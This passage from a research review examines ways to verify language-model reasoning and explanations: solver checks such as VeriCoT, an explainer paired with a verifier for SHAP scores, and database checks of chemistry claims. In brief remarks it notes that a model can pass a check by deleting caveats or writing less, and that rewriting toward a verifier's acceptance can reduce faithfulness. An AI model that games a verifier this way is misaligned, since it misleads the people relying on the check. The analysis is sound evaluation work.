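4. If it doesn't follow, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with earlier statements and tries again.

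To decide whether a step $s$ follows from a set of statements $F$, the solver looks for a situation in which $F$ is true and $s$ is false. If there is none, the step follows.

In Feng and colleagues' example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the reasoning | Premise VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
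| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies | none needed | – |

The third step follows from the rule in the document because it is a narrower claim than the rule. If the document contained no such rule, VeriCoT would label the step "ungrounded".

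The example also shows how easy it is to misjudge a formula. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report the wrong claim "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But the added premise only implies that Charlie is at most 18, so he could be 15 or younger, and the claim would be unsupported rather than contradicted. To contradict it, VeriCoT would also need a premise that sets a minimum age, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

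### What happens after a failure

VeriCoT returns the failed steps to the model along with the formulas, the premises and the type of error, and the model rewrites its reasoning. Feng and colleagues give one example of each error type:

- **Ungrounded.** In a logic puzzle, the model claimed that no animal ate any other except the mouse, which ate the tiger. No premise supported this (in fact, the puzzle says that the rabbit eats the dog). The model removed the claim.
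- **Contradiction.** A biomedical answer said that certain channels in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. But one premise limited the channels to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and another gave the drug molecules a weight above that. The model found a different argument.
- **Untranslatable.** In a tax case, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic can't express that something is merely possible, and the model deleted the sentence.

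Deleting the sentence about jurisdiction made the reasoning easier to check but also removed a caveat. A model can therefore pass the check by writing less, just as it can raise its share of correct claims by making fewer claims.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). On average, feedback raised the share of reasoning chains that passed by 12.3 percentage points, and the share that both passed and had the right answer by 9.5 points. The 12.3-point average seems to use the better of two versions of the system for each dataset. The version in the table below, which also has a language model judge the premises, gained 11.6 points in chains that passed and 9.5 points in chains that passed with the right answer.

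| Dataset | Wrong answers, all chains | Passed before feedback | Wrong answers among these | Passed after feedback | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 24.2% | 45.2% | 5.9% | 60.6% | 9.6% |
| BioASQ | 18.6% | 25.3% | 15.7% | 36.9% | 16.2% |
| SARA | 20.0% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 23.0% | 14.5% |

VeriCoT clearly works on the logic puzzles, where the prompt contains all the facts and rules. Its verdict is much less informative about the biomedical answers. By these figures, 84% of the chains it accepted at first had the right answer, but so did about 80% of those it rejected, and with only 340 questions that difference could easily be chance. The final answer is only a rough guide to whether the verifier was right, however, because a chain with a real flaw sometimes still reaches the right answer.

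Feedback made more chains pass but did not make the model much more accurate. Of the additional chains that passed, 80–83% had the right answer, compared with 76–81% of all answers before feedback. After the rewriting, accuracy fell by two percentage points on the puzzles and one on the biomedical questions, and rose by one on tax law.

VeriCoT may be more useful for selecting training data. Feng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on chains that had passed, and it answered 51.1% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains.

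### Wrong translations and false premises

The solver checks only the formulas, so a mistranslation can make it pass a bad argument or reject a good one. Suppose an explanation says, "Only adults should take aspirin. Ben is an adult. So Ben should take aspirin." This doesn't follow, because Ben may have a stomach ulcer. But if the model translates the first sentence as "All adults should take aspirin", the solver will accept the conclusion. Translating the formulas back into ordinary language helps reveal such errors, and the 2025 successor to Explanation-Refiner does this to measure how much meaning its translation preserves.

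Even a perfect translation doesn't protect against false premises. For example, the argument "Every medicine sold without a prescription is safe for children. Aspirin is sold without a prescription. So aspirin is safe for children" is logically valid, but its first premise is false and the advice is dangerous. In the 2024 study, human reviewers found that about 2% of the refined QASC explanations contained a false statement, even though Isabelle had accepted them. One was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong because snakes are tetrapods.

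VeriCoT could make this problem worse, because it prompts a language model for whatever premise would make a step follow, and the model may invent one. A language-model judge therefore checks whether each premise attributed to a document is really in it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. On the tax cases, it approved 93.5% of the document premises and 83.9% of the common-sense premises. If an argument rests on three common-sense premises and each independently has an 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all three will be acceptable only 59% of the time. Still, checking a list of premises is easier for a human reviewer than looking for hidden assumptions in a paragraph.

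Logical validity is also not evidence of faithfulness. GPT-5.2's explanation of the car dilemma could easily pass a solver: when the numbers are equal, take no action; the numbers are equal; so take no action. Only the version with the genders swapped showed that the model didn't consistently follow this rule. Rewriting an explanation until the solver accepts it may even make it less faithful, because the model may end up with a valid argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

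## Explaining a classifier's output: one model writes, another checks

A credit-scoring program can't describe its decisions in words, but other software can score how much each input raised or lowered the program's output. A checker can compare an explanation with these scores, whereas there is rarely anything so definite to check against when a language model explains its own reasoning. In one design, a language model turns the scores into prose and a second model checks the result.

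### From scores to a faulty explanation

The best-known scores come from SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a program puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20%. It would put one particular applicant's risk at 50% if given only the loan amount, 30% if given only the income, and 70% if given both. The loan amount adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 35. Income adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to the 50-point difference between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Another method, LIME, varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output.

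Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined SHAP and LIME scores for a program that predicts loan defaults. One applicant, aged 34 and earning $92,000 a year, wanted to borrow another $92,000 for a business venture, and the program put the risk of default at 94%. Here are four of the scores (a positive score means a higher risk), with what a small language model wrote about each input:

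| Input | Score | The model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | not mentioned |
| Venture as the purpose | −0.0720 | raises the risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | raises the risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | raises the risk |

The explanation first attributed the result to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status", but age wasn't among the scores in the prompt. It was right that renting a home raised the risk, but it reversed the effects of three other factors and left out by far the largest one. The model, phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters, and a single case can't show how often such errors occur.

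Larger models make similar mistakes when the scores contradict common sense. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tables with every factor's direction reversed, so that scoring goals might count against a football team. The models wrote the original, more plausible direction for 15% to 31% of the factors. With unaltered tables, they got at most 4% of directions wrong. These errors are hard to notice without the scores, because the false statements are what a reader would expect.

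Some systems still rely mainly on the prompt. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. For each suspicious customer, the system passes the ten largest of 280 SHAP scores to a language model. The paper lists only prompt rules and periodic human review as safeguards against misleading explanations.

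### The explainer and the verifier

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, put a second model between the writer and the reader. They tested five scoring methods, each on a different dataset, including SHAP for income predictions, LIME for diamond prices and heatmaps for image recognition. A program turned the heatmaps into text first. The procedure has four steps:

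1. **Write.** The explainer's prompt contains its role, some guidelines, a description of the data and the scoring method, and the scores. It tells the model to rely only on the numbers supplied and to think step by step before answering.
2. **Check.** The verifier has to work through four criteria: whether the explanation matches the scores, whether it is logically coherent, whether it is complete, and whether it contains anything invented, such as a cause that the scores don't support. Fifteen more specific instructions include checking that no two features have swapped places.
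3. **Give a verdict.** The verifier fills in a fixed format with "accept" or "reject", a short justification and one of six error types. A program can act on this without interpreting free text.
4. **Rewrite.** After a rejection, the explainer receives its previous explanation and the verifier's justification, along with the scores, and tries again.

In one example, an explanation of the income predictions ranked weekly working hours second and left out race. The verifier wrote in its justification that working hours should come first and that race was missing, which gave the explainer specific errors to correct.

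The explanations were also easier to read than the raw scores. By a standard readability formula, readers would need about 13 years of schooling to understand the best writing model's text, compared with almost 22 for the raw scores.

### What got past the verifier

Mermigkis and colleagues used three open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters. Each wrote explanations until a verifier had rejected 200, and the researchers then labelled all the explanations by hand. The best results came from gpt-oss:20b as the writer and qwen3:30b as the verifier:

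| | Explanation is wrong | Explanation is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects it | 182 | 18 | 200 |
| Verifier accepts it | 27 | 713 | 740 |
| Total | 209 | 731 | 940 |

Before checking, 22.2% of the explanations were wrong. Of the 740 explanations the verifier accepted, 27 (3.6%) were wrong. It rejected 87% of the wrong explanations, and 91% of its rejections were justified.

The paper's text doesn't quite match these numbers. It defines a false positive as a correct explanation that the verifier rejects, and a false negative as a wrong one that the verifier accepts. Under those definitions, the verifier would have rejected 209 explanations, although the team stopped at 200. The counts add up only if the two terms are swapped, as they are above.

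The text also says that the verifier blocked 164 of the 209 wrong explanations, but the correct number is 182. The error seems to come from subtracting all 45 of the verifier's mistakes from 209. Of those mistakes, 18 were rejections of correct explanations, which didn't let any errors through.

### Why accuracy misleads

When deepseek-r1:14b checked the same 940 explanations, it caught only 9 of the 209 wrong ones and rejected 23 correct ones. Its accuracy was still 76.3%, because most of the explanations were correct and it accepted almost everything. Accepting all 940 would have given an accuracy of 77.8%.

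The full results, recalculated from the paper's counts, make the difference clearer:

| Writer | Verifier | Wrong before checking | Wrong among accepted | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | qwen3 | 22.2% | 3.6% | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss | deepseek-r1 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 76.3% |
| deepseek-r1 | gpt-oss | 32.5% | 10.2% | 181 of 234 | 19 of 486 | 90.0% |
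| deepseek-r1 | qwen3 | 32.5% | 11.2% | 183 of 234 | 80 of 486 | 81.8% |
| qwen3 | gpt-oss | 41.0% | 6.9% | 170 of 188 | 30 of 271 | 89.5% |
| qwen3 | deepseek-r1 | 41.0% | 40.7% | 4 of 188 | 3 of 271 | 59.3% |

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.86 when qwen3 checks gpt-oss's explanations and 0.02 when deepseek-r1 does. Another measure is *verifier gain*, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It is 18.6 percentage points for qwen3 and 0.2 for deepseek-r1. Verifier gain doesn't count the correct explanations that a strict verifier rejects.

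Mermigkis and colleagues call qwen3 the strongest verifier, but the evidence for this is mixed. The only explanations that both qwen3 and gpt-oss checked were deepseek-r1's. They caught almost the same number of errors, but qwen3 rejected four times as many correct explanations. Qwen3's high score in the best pair may be partly because gpt-oss's explanations were easy to check.

### Planted errors

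Some kinds of error are too rare to study by waiting for them to occur. The team therefore took valid explanations and damaged them in six ways:

- swapping an important feature with another
- swapping two minor features
- reversing a stated relationship
- leaving out a feature
- inserting invented content
- cutting the explanation short

They used these to test how much the verifier's detailed prompt mattered. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that were correct, with no rewriting allowed:

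| Verifier | Full prompt | Without the 15 instructions | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3:30b | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| deepseek-r1:14b | 40.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

The detailed instructions probably help, but the test looks very small. All the percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, and the paper mentions 30 planted cases elsewhere. If this test also used 30, removing the instructions made qwen3 and gpt-oss miss only two more errors each.

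The paper's other scores also imply that every explanation in this test was faulty, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Planted errors were also easier to catch than natural ones. With the full prompt, deepseek-r1 caught 40% of the planted errors but no more than 4% of the errors that the other models made on their own. Qwen3 caught 100% of the planted errors and 78% to 87% of the natural ones. Testing a verifier only on planted errors would therefore overestimate how well it catches natural ones.

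The same caution applies when a better model writes the explanations, because it makes fewer mistakes but a verifier may miss a larger share of them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors more easily in the work of Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a verifier, Sonnet 4 labelled nearly everything as correct, much as deepseek-r1 did with the explanations.

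### Rewriting until the verifier accepts

Mermigkis and colleagues tested the rewriting step on 65 faulty explanations, 35 with natural faults and 30 with planted ones, and allowed up to ten rewrites of each. Three of the four pairs of models ended with 63 accepted explanations and the fourth with 64. The best pair needed one or two rewrites in about three-quarters of the cases.

The verifier's acceptance doesn't establish that the new explanations were correct, and the paper reports no separate check of them. In the main test, qwen3 accepted 27 of gpt-oss's 209 wrong explanations, or about 13%. If a writer produced ten wrong rewrites and the verifier had an independent 13% chance of accepting each, it would have a 75% chance of accepting at least one.

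Real rewrites should do better than this, because the writer is given the verifier's objections. But the cases that need many attempts are probably the hard ones. If only a fifth of the attempts at hard cases are right, and qwen3 accepts right and wrong attempts at the same rates as in the main test, about 35% of the explanations it accepts for those cases will be wrong.

A verifier that accepts a mistake can also stop the writer from correcting it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had small models answer questions about medical images and check their own answers over five turns. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 67% to 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end with the verifier's approval, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

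An explanation takes 2 + 2*K* model calls, where *K* is the number of rewrites. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate five to seven calls per explanation, or about three minutes at 30 seconds per call. That estimate seems to apply to explanations that need rewriting. qwen3 accepted 79% of gpt-oss's explanations at the first attempt, and those need only two calls each. If each rejected explanation took two rewrites, the average would be about three calls.

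The team also tested whether the writer's uncertainty, measured from its word probabilities, could predict which first drafts would need at least three rewrites or fail altogether. For the best pair of models, these drafts had higher uncertainty than the others in 66% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For another pair the figure was 43%, so uncertainty can't replace the verifier.

### Does the verifier need to be a different model?

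Mermigkis and colleagues always used different models to write and check the explanations, because a model may miss its own errors. They never had a model check its own explanations, so their results don't show how much using a different model helped.

Other studies suggest using a different model as the checker does help. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on logic, mathematics and factual questions. Checking helped most when the verifier came from a different model family, and helped less the more similar the verifier's answers were to the writer's. Jin and colleagues had six models judge wrong answers without revealing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

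Hiding the first answer, as Chain-of-Verification does, didn't stop Jin and colleagues' models from repeating mistakes. When the models answered a question again without seeing their first wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and the questions were about images, so the figure may be much lower for a strong model that explains a table of scores.

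The verifier's ability matters too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

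The evidence from this experiment is limited because the errors were planted rather than Claude's own, so the test couldn't measure whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run of uncertain origin. Still, deepseek-r1's results show that using a different model is not enough. A developer should choose a verifier by measuring how many real errors it catches, and prefer one from another family if two perform about equally well.

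### Checking the scores with a program

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a language model only to read the explanation and fill in a form. The form records each factor's *rank* (its place in order of importance), *sign* (whether it raises or lowers the output) and *value* (for example, 22 fouls). An ordinary program then compares the form with the original table, which is cheaper than using a language model to compare the numbers.

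The check worked well in a small test with GPT-4o as the reader. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the scores before the explanations were written, the check flagged all 60 resulting explanations. It also flagged 8 of 60 explanations written by people, but 7 of those did contain a mistake or an ambiguous statement, leaving one false alarm among the 53 that the researchers considered correct. Shuffling usually introduces several errors at once, so the test doesn't show how reliably the method catches a single error.

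*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used this check to guide rewriting. The study started with 100 explanations, each covering four factors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and reader, the program flagged 30 explanations at first and 3 after two rewrites.

The feedback named the faulty factor and the type of error but didn't give the right answer. Claude could usually find the answer in the table, but weaker models needed more help. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp still had 14 flagged explanations with this feedback, but only 5 when it was also told what to change.

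Adding a critic that suggested ways to make the text flow better undid most of the improvement, leaving 25 to 28 explanations flagged. For example, it proposed putting all the favourable factors together, which changed their order of importance.

The model that fills in the form can misread the explanation. One text about a football match said the second factor "slightly" improved the team's chances and called the third a "minor" boost, so readers could disagree about which mattered more. When He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites with each of five models, 27 explanations were still flagged, and 23 of the flags came from such misreadings. A majority vote among five models reduced the problem for most writing models but made it worse for DeepSeek, which read the explanations better than the other models did.

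The drop from 30 to 3 may also overstate the improvement. The same check guided the rewriting and counted the errors, and He and Martens didn't look for faulty explanations that had passed it.

A program can check for omissions too. Pratama and Tseng propose three tests: every factor mentioned must be in the prompt's list, its direction must match its score, and the largest factor must appear. The faulty loan explanation fails all three. Pratama and Tseng write that these tests need no model calls, but something still has to determine whether the prose presents income as raising or lowering the risk. This step would be unnecessary if the writer also filled in the form, though the form and the prose could then disagree. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanations, measures the share of the total SHAP score belonging to the factors an explanation mentions. The system's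 explanations covered 94% of the total.

None of these programs can check *why* a factor mattered. An explanation might add that fouls hurt a team's chances of an award because people dislike aggressive play, and the scores neither support nor contradict that. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried measuring how improbable such statements were according to a language model. In isolated sentences, making a statement less reasonable raised its improbability in 42 of 47 cases, but the measure didn't reliably identify explanations written from reversed tables. A second model is more useful for checking these reasons, while a program can check the ranks, signs and values. The program would be suitable for most of the six types of error that Mermigkis and colleagues planted.

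An explanation that passes every check still depends on the quality of the scores. In the loan study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors, but SHAP ranked LIME's top factor eleventh. The scores can also hide a cause. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 factors because the lender's credit grade, which ranked second, already took past defaults into account. An explanation could match the scores perfectly and still omit that an earlier default had counted against the applicant.

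## Chemistry answers checked against databases

SHAP scores cover only one decision by one program. Chemists have much broader references in public databases, which list formulas, crystal structures and energies for a huge number of substances. A program can look up a language model's claim in these databases and, if the claim is wrong, correct it from the same record.

Polat and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. They put 528 questions about molecules and crystals to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, three times each. The substances ranged from very well known to rare or recently reported.

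### From a sentence to a database record

Suppose a model is explaining the antibiotic ampicillin and gives its formula as C16H19N3O5S. The system works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A program finds the formula and links it to the name "ampicillin". It uses fixed text patterns, not a language model.
2. **Check.** The program starts with the cheapest test, which is whether the formula is well formed. It is, so the program looks up ampicillin in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and finds C16H19N3O4S.
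3. **Correct.** Since the formulas differ, the program puts PubChem's version in a new prompt and the model answers again.

The wrong formula has one oxygen atom too many. It is the formula of amoxicillin, a closely related antibiotic, so no test of the formula alone could have caught the mistake. If the model had given the right formula, the program would have left its answer unchanged.

Most checks take little computation. Simple syntax tests settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, lookups of names and structures settled 48.7%, and tables of properties settled the other 10.4%. The last resort was a quantum-mechanical calculation of a property, which the main test never required. *PHYVER* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also checks claims about materials against physical evidence of several levels of accuracy, and describes calculating everything from first principles as inflexible.

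### How many errors the loop removed

The three main kinds of claim were molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a substance forms from its elements) and space groups (the 230 types of symmetry a crystal can have). The table counts pairs of a question and a model. The error rates leave out answers in which the program found no value.

| Claim | Wrong before checking | Corrected | Broken | Pairs compared |
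|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 86 | 6 | 444 |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 45 | 18 | 369 |
| Space group | 5.8% | 5 | 7 | 258 |

The error rate for formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Answers about formation energies improved less, and the small net loss in accuracy on space groups could easily be due to chance.

When the verifier flagged a wrong claim, the model corrected it 80% to 97% of the time. Detection recall varied far more, from 19% to 94%. Correcting a claim mostly means copying the right value from the prompt, so here too the hard part is detection.

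The verifier also helped the strongest models less, because they made fewer mistakes for it to fix. Qwen3-235B accounted for 131 of the 248 errors in the unchecked answers, DeepSeek v4 Pro for 53, Claude Sonnet 5 for 46 and GPT-5.5 for 18.

There was more room for improvement on obscure facts. In a separate test on the half-lives of 63 isotopes, the share of correct answers rose from 81% to 91% overall, and from 44% to 76% for superheavy and exotic isotopes. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%. Polat and colleagues call these two models' gains suggestive, because neither was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With two more runs, GPT-5.5's gain was significant under one of the two corrections they used.

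### The error-reduction identity

The effect of the loop on the error rate follows from one equation:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\varphi\rho$$

- $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares of claims that are wrong before and after checking.
- $r_d$ is detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- $r_p$ is repair success, the share of flagged wrong claims that the rewrite corrects.
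- $\varphi$ is the share of right claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
- $\rho$ is the share of those mistakenly flagged claims that the rewrite breaks.

A claim that ends up wrong either started wrong and wasn't fixed, or started right and was made wrong by the loop. The loop fixes a wrong claim only if it flags the claim and rewrites it successfully, which happens with probability $r_d r_p$, so a share $1 - r_d r_p$ of the wrong claims remains. It also flags a share $\varphi\rho$ of the right claims and makes them wrong. Adding the two groups gives $e_1$. This is the earlier equation for self-revision, with detection and rewriting separated.

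Of every 100 formulas, 22 were wrong ($e_0 = 0.22$), the verifier flagged about 18 of those ($r_d = 0.82$), and the model corrected 17.5 of the flagged ones ($r_p = 0.97$). If the loop made almost no correct formulas wrong, 4.5% would still be wrong, and Polat and colleagues observed about 4%.

The close match is partly luck, because two differences from the prediction partly cancel out. The table shows that the loop corrected 19.4 of every 100 formulas, more than predicted, and broke 1.4, which the calculation had treated as negligible.

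The equation also shows why better rewriting wouldn't have helped much with formation energies. In a test on stored answers, the verifier caught only 31% of the wrong ones. At that recall, even perfect rewriting would lower the error rate only from 31.3% to 21.6%.

As with self-revision, the loop can introduce more errors than it fixes when few claims are wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are wrong, and the loop catches 80% of them and repairs 90% of those it catches. It fixes 3.6 claims. If it also flags 20% of the 95 correct claims and makes a fifth of those wrong, it introduces 3.8 errors, so the answers get slightly worse.

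### Self-critique without outside data

Polat and colleagues also had the models check their own answers without a database. When the models criticised and rewrote their answers for formation energies, they made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

Chain-of-Verification, where a model answers questions about its own draft, did not meaningfully reduce errors either. With it, the error rate fell from 31.3% to 29.5% for formation energies and from 21.7% to 18.8% for formulas, but rose from 5.8% to 6.0% for space groups. The method took four model calls per answer, compared with an average of 1.75 for the database loop.

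### Looking up every substance in advance

A simpler design retrieves the facts for every question and puts them in the first prompt. In an idealised version, the facts came from the same records the researchers used for grading. Only 0.3% of the formulas given were wrong, but 42.0% of the answers contained no usable formula. The correction loop therefore did better when the scoring included answers without a usable formula.

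However, a realistic version, in which a program searched PubChem for each name, did much better on formulas than the idealised one. The search found the right formula for all 141 compounds. The models then got 0.2% of formulas wrong and gave no usable formula in 4.8% of answers. Since the facts were right in both versions, the difference probably comes from how the prompts presented them.

For formulas, live lookup in advance for every prompt seems better than the correction loop. The loop needed 3.2 times fewer lookups, but lookups are cheap, and the loop's extra model calls cost more than it saved. Polat and colleagues estimate that all 6,336 answers would cost about $46 with the loop and $26 with advance lookup.

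Crystals were much harder to look up. The live program found a space group for only 27 of 127 crystals and a formation energy for 23 of 101. When it searched for rutile, one form of titanium dioxide, it retrieved the symmetry of another form because it looked up the most stable crystal with that composition. The verifier's own lookup avoids this error by searching for the named form. With the live program's retrieval, error rates were close to those without retrieval, and more than half of the answers gave no value.

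Another option is *best-of-eight sampling*, in which a model writes eight answers and the system keeps the one it ranks highest. This did better than the correction loop on formation energies but cost about $212, eight times as much as single answers. It can't help when all eight answers are wrong, but a database can supply a value that the model never produced.

### Detectors that compare several answers

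A verifier can also look for signs of uncertainty instead of consulting a reference. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposes one method, *sampling consistency*, which samples several responses to the same prompt and measures whether they agree. The responses should mostly match if the model has learned a fact, and are more likely to differ if it is guessing.

The version in the chemistry study collected eight answers and flagged the value if the most common answer appeared no more than twice. A weakness is that it compares exact values, so −1.80 and −1.81 count as a disagreement even when they differ only by rounding.

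*Semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model gives eight different formation energies, six within rounding of −1.80 and the other two −2.10 and −2.50. Sampling consistency flags the answer because no exact value appears twice. Semantic entropy puts the six similar values in one group and each of the others in its own group, which gives an entropy of 0.74. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the largest possible entropy, here ln 8, so that scores run from 0 to 1. If the chemistry study scales entropy the same way, the resulting score of 0.35 is below its threshold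 of 0.44, and the detector would accept the answer.

The study also tested a model judge, a strong reasoning model that classified each claim as correct or incorrect without using tools. The table gives each detector's verifier precision, then its detection recall, on the same stored answers.

| Detector | Formula | Formation energy | Space group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database verifier | 51% / 92% | 55% / 31% | 20% / 69% |
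| Model judge | 86% / 71% | 53% / 53% | 67% / 38% |
| Sampling consistency | 40% / 85% | 36% / 67% | 17% / 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 31% / 93% | 51% / 57% | 27% / 20% |

None of the four methods is best in every respect. The judge raised the fewest false alarms on formulas but missed 29% of the errors. On formation energies, sampling consistency caught more than twice as many errors as the database verifier, but nearly two-thirds of its flags were mistaken. Only the database verifier can supply the right value after flagging a wrong one.

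Polat and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was a weaker guide to its accuracy than the share of checked claims in its answer that passed. On average, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, while the share of claims that passed differed by 9.3.

### When all the answers agree on the same mistake

Like Hintsanen's filter, these detectors miss mistakes the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for *confabulations*, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a different one.

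A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of older models and tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. For longer texts, the team split the output into claims, wrote questions about each, and sampled three new answers per question. Without this step, differences in the topics covered could look like uncertainty about the facts.

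Repeated errors are common in some models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question three times. The models had a dominant repeated answer for 16% to 77% of the questions they got wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. One model, asked what sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, answered baseball all three times.

The problem also affects newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that for between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group, so their semantic entropy was zero. On four of seven datasets, standard semantic entropy detected GPT-5.4's hallucinations no better than chance.

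Some of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used numerical representations of meaning, which can be almost identical for two answers that differ by one digit. An answer dated 15 December 2021 might end up in the same group as one dated 15 December 2022. The chemistry study instead grouped similar values, which works better for numbers.

Polat and colleagues expected sampling consistency to miss errors in rare formulas because all eight answers would contain the same error. But it caught 86% of the wrong formulas, and on average the most common formula appeared in only 21% of the samples. The samples probably disagreed because a long formula can be wrong in many ways, whereas a question about an athlete's sport has only a few plausible answers.

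### Values the program cannot read

The database verifier can check only the values it extracts from an answer. It found a value in 91.8% of the answers about formation energy and 80.0% of those about formulas, but in only 54.1% of those about space groups. It missed some values because of subscript characters. For example, it recognises aspirin's formula as C9H8O4 but not as C₉H₈O₄. It also missed numbers without units and short answers that didn't repeat the substance's name.

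The researchers recorded unreadable answers as having no value rather than as wrong. This could have biased the results if the checking loop had changed how often the models used subscripts. But the miss rate due to subscripts was 23.8% without checking and 24.1% with it, so the formulas didn't improve because they were easier to read.

In a test on 35 physical constants, a parsing error made the checking and correction loop look more effective than it was. The loop seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%, but the researchers reviewed the 29 flagged answers and found that about 23 were correct. The models had written numbers such as 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the program had dropped the exponent. After the correction prompt, the models wrote the same numbers in a form the program could read. With a better parser, accuracy was 95.0% before checking and 95.7% after.

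Similarly, about a quarter of Chain-of-Verification's answers on formation energy used a typographic minus sign that the program misread. The 29.5% error rate above treats both kinds of minus sign alike.

### Correct values under another convention

A claim can also disagree with the database and still be right. The clearest case is the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The verifier flagged 116 band gaps as wrong because they differed from its calculated reference values, but 107 of them were correct experimental values.

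Materials Project's *Electronic Structure*, part of the documentation for a database of calculated material properties, warns that the database's band gaps are typically about 40% lower than measured ones. A material with a measured gap of 1.0 electronvolt might be listed at 0.6. A language model trained on laboratory papers will probably give the measured value, and changing it to match the database would make the answer less accurate.

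Polat and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a value that matched either documented convention, which lowered the measured error rate for band gaps from 34.6% to zero. The same change lowered the rate for formation energies only from 33.7% to 31.3%, so most of those errors were real.

This more lenient rule can let misleading comparisons through. For example, an explanation could compare one material's measured gap with another's calculated gap, and both numbers would pass. A stricter verifier could require explanations to include how each value was obtained.

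An outdated reference can do similar damage. In the test on physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave the right value for every constant, but the loop lowered their scores to 97.1% and 94.3% because the verifier used an old convention for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, whose value depends on the choice of standard pressure. Updating the reference eliminated the drop for both models. Developers who adopt a database therefore need to check its conventions on a sample of flagged claims before letting the loop rewrite answers.

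### Correct facts and faulty reasoning

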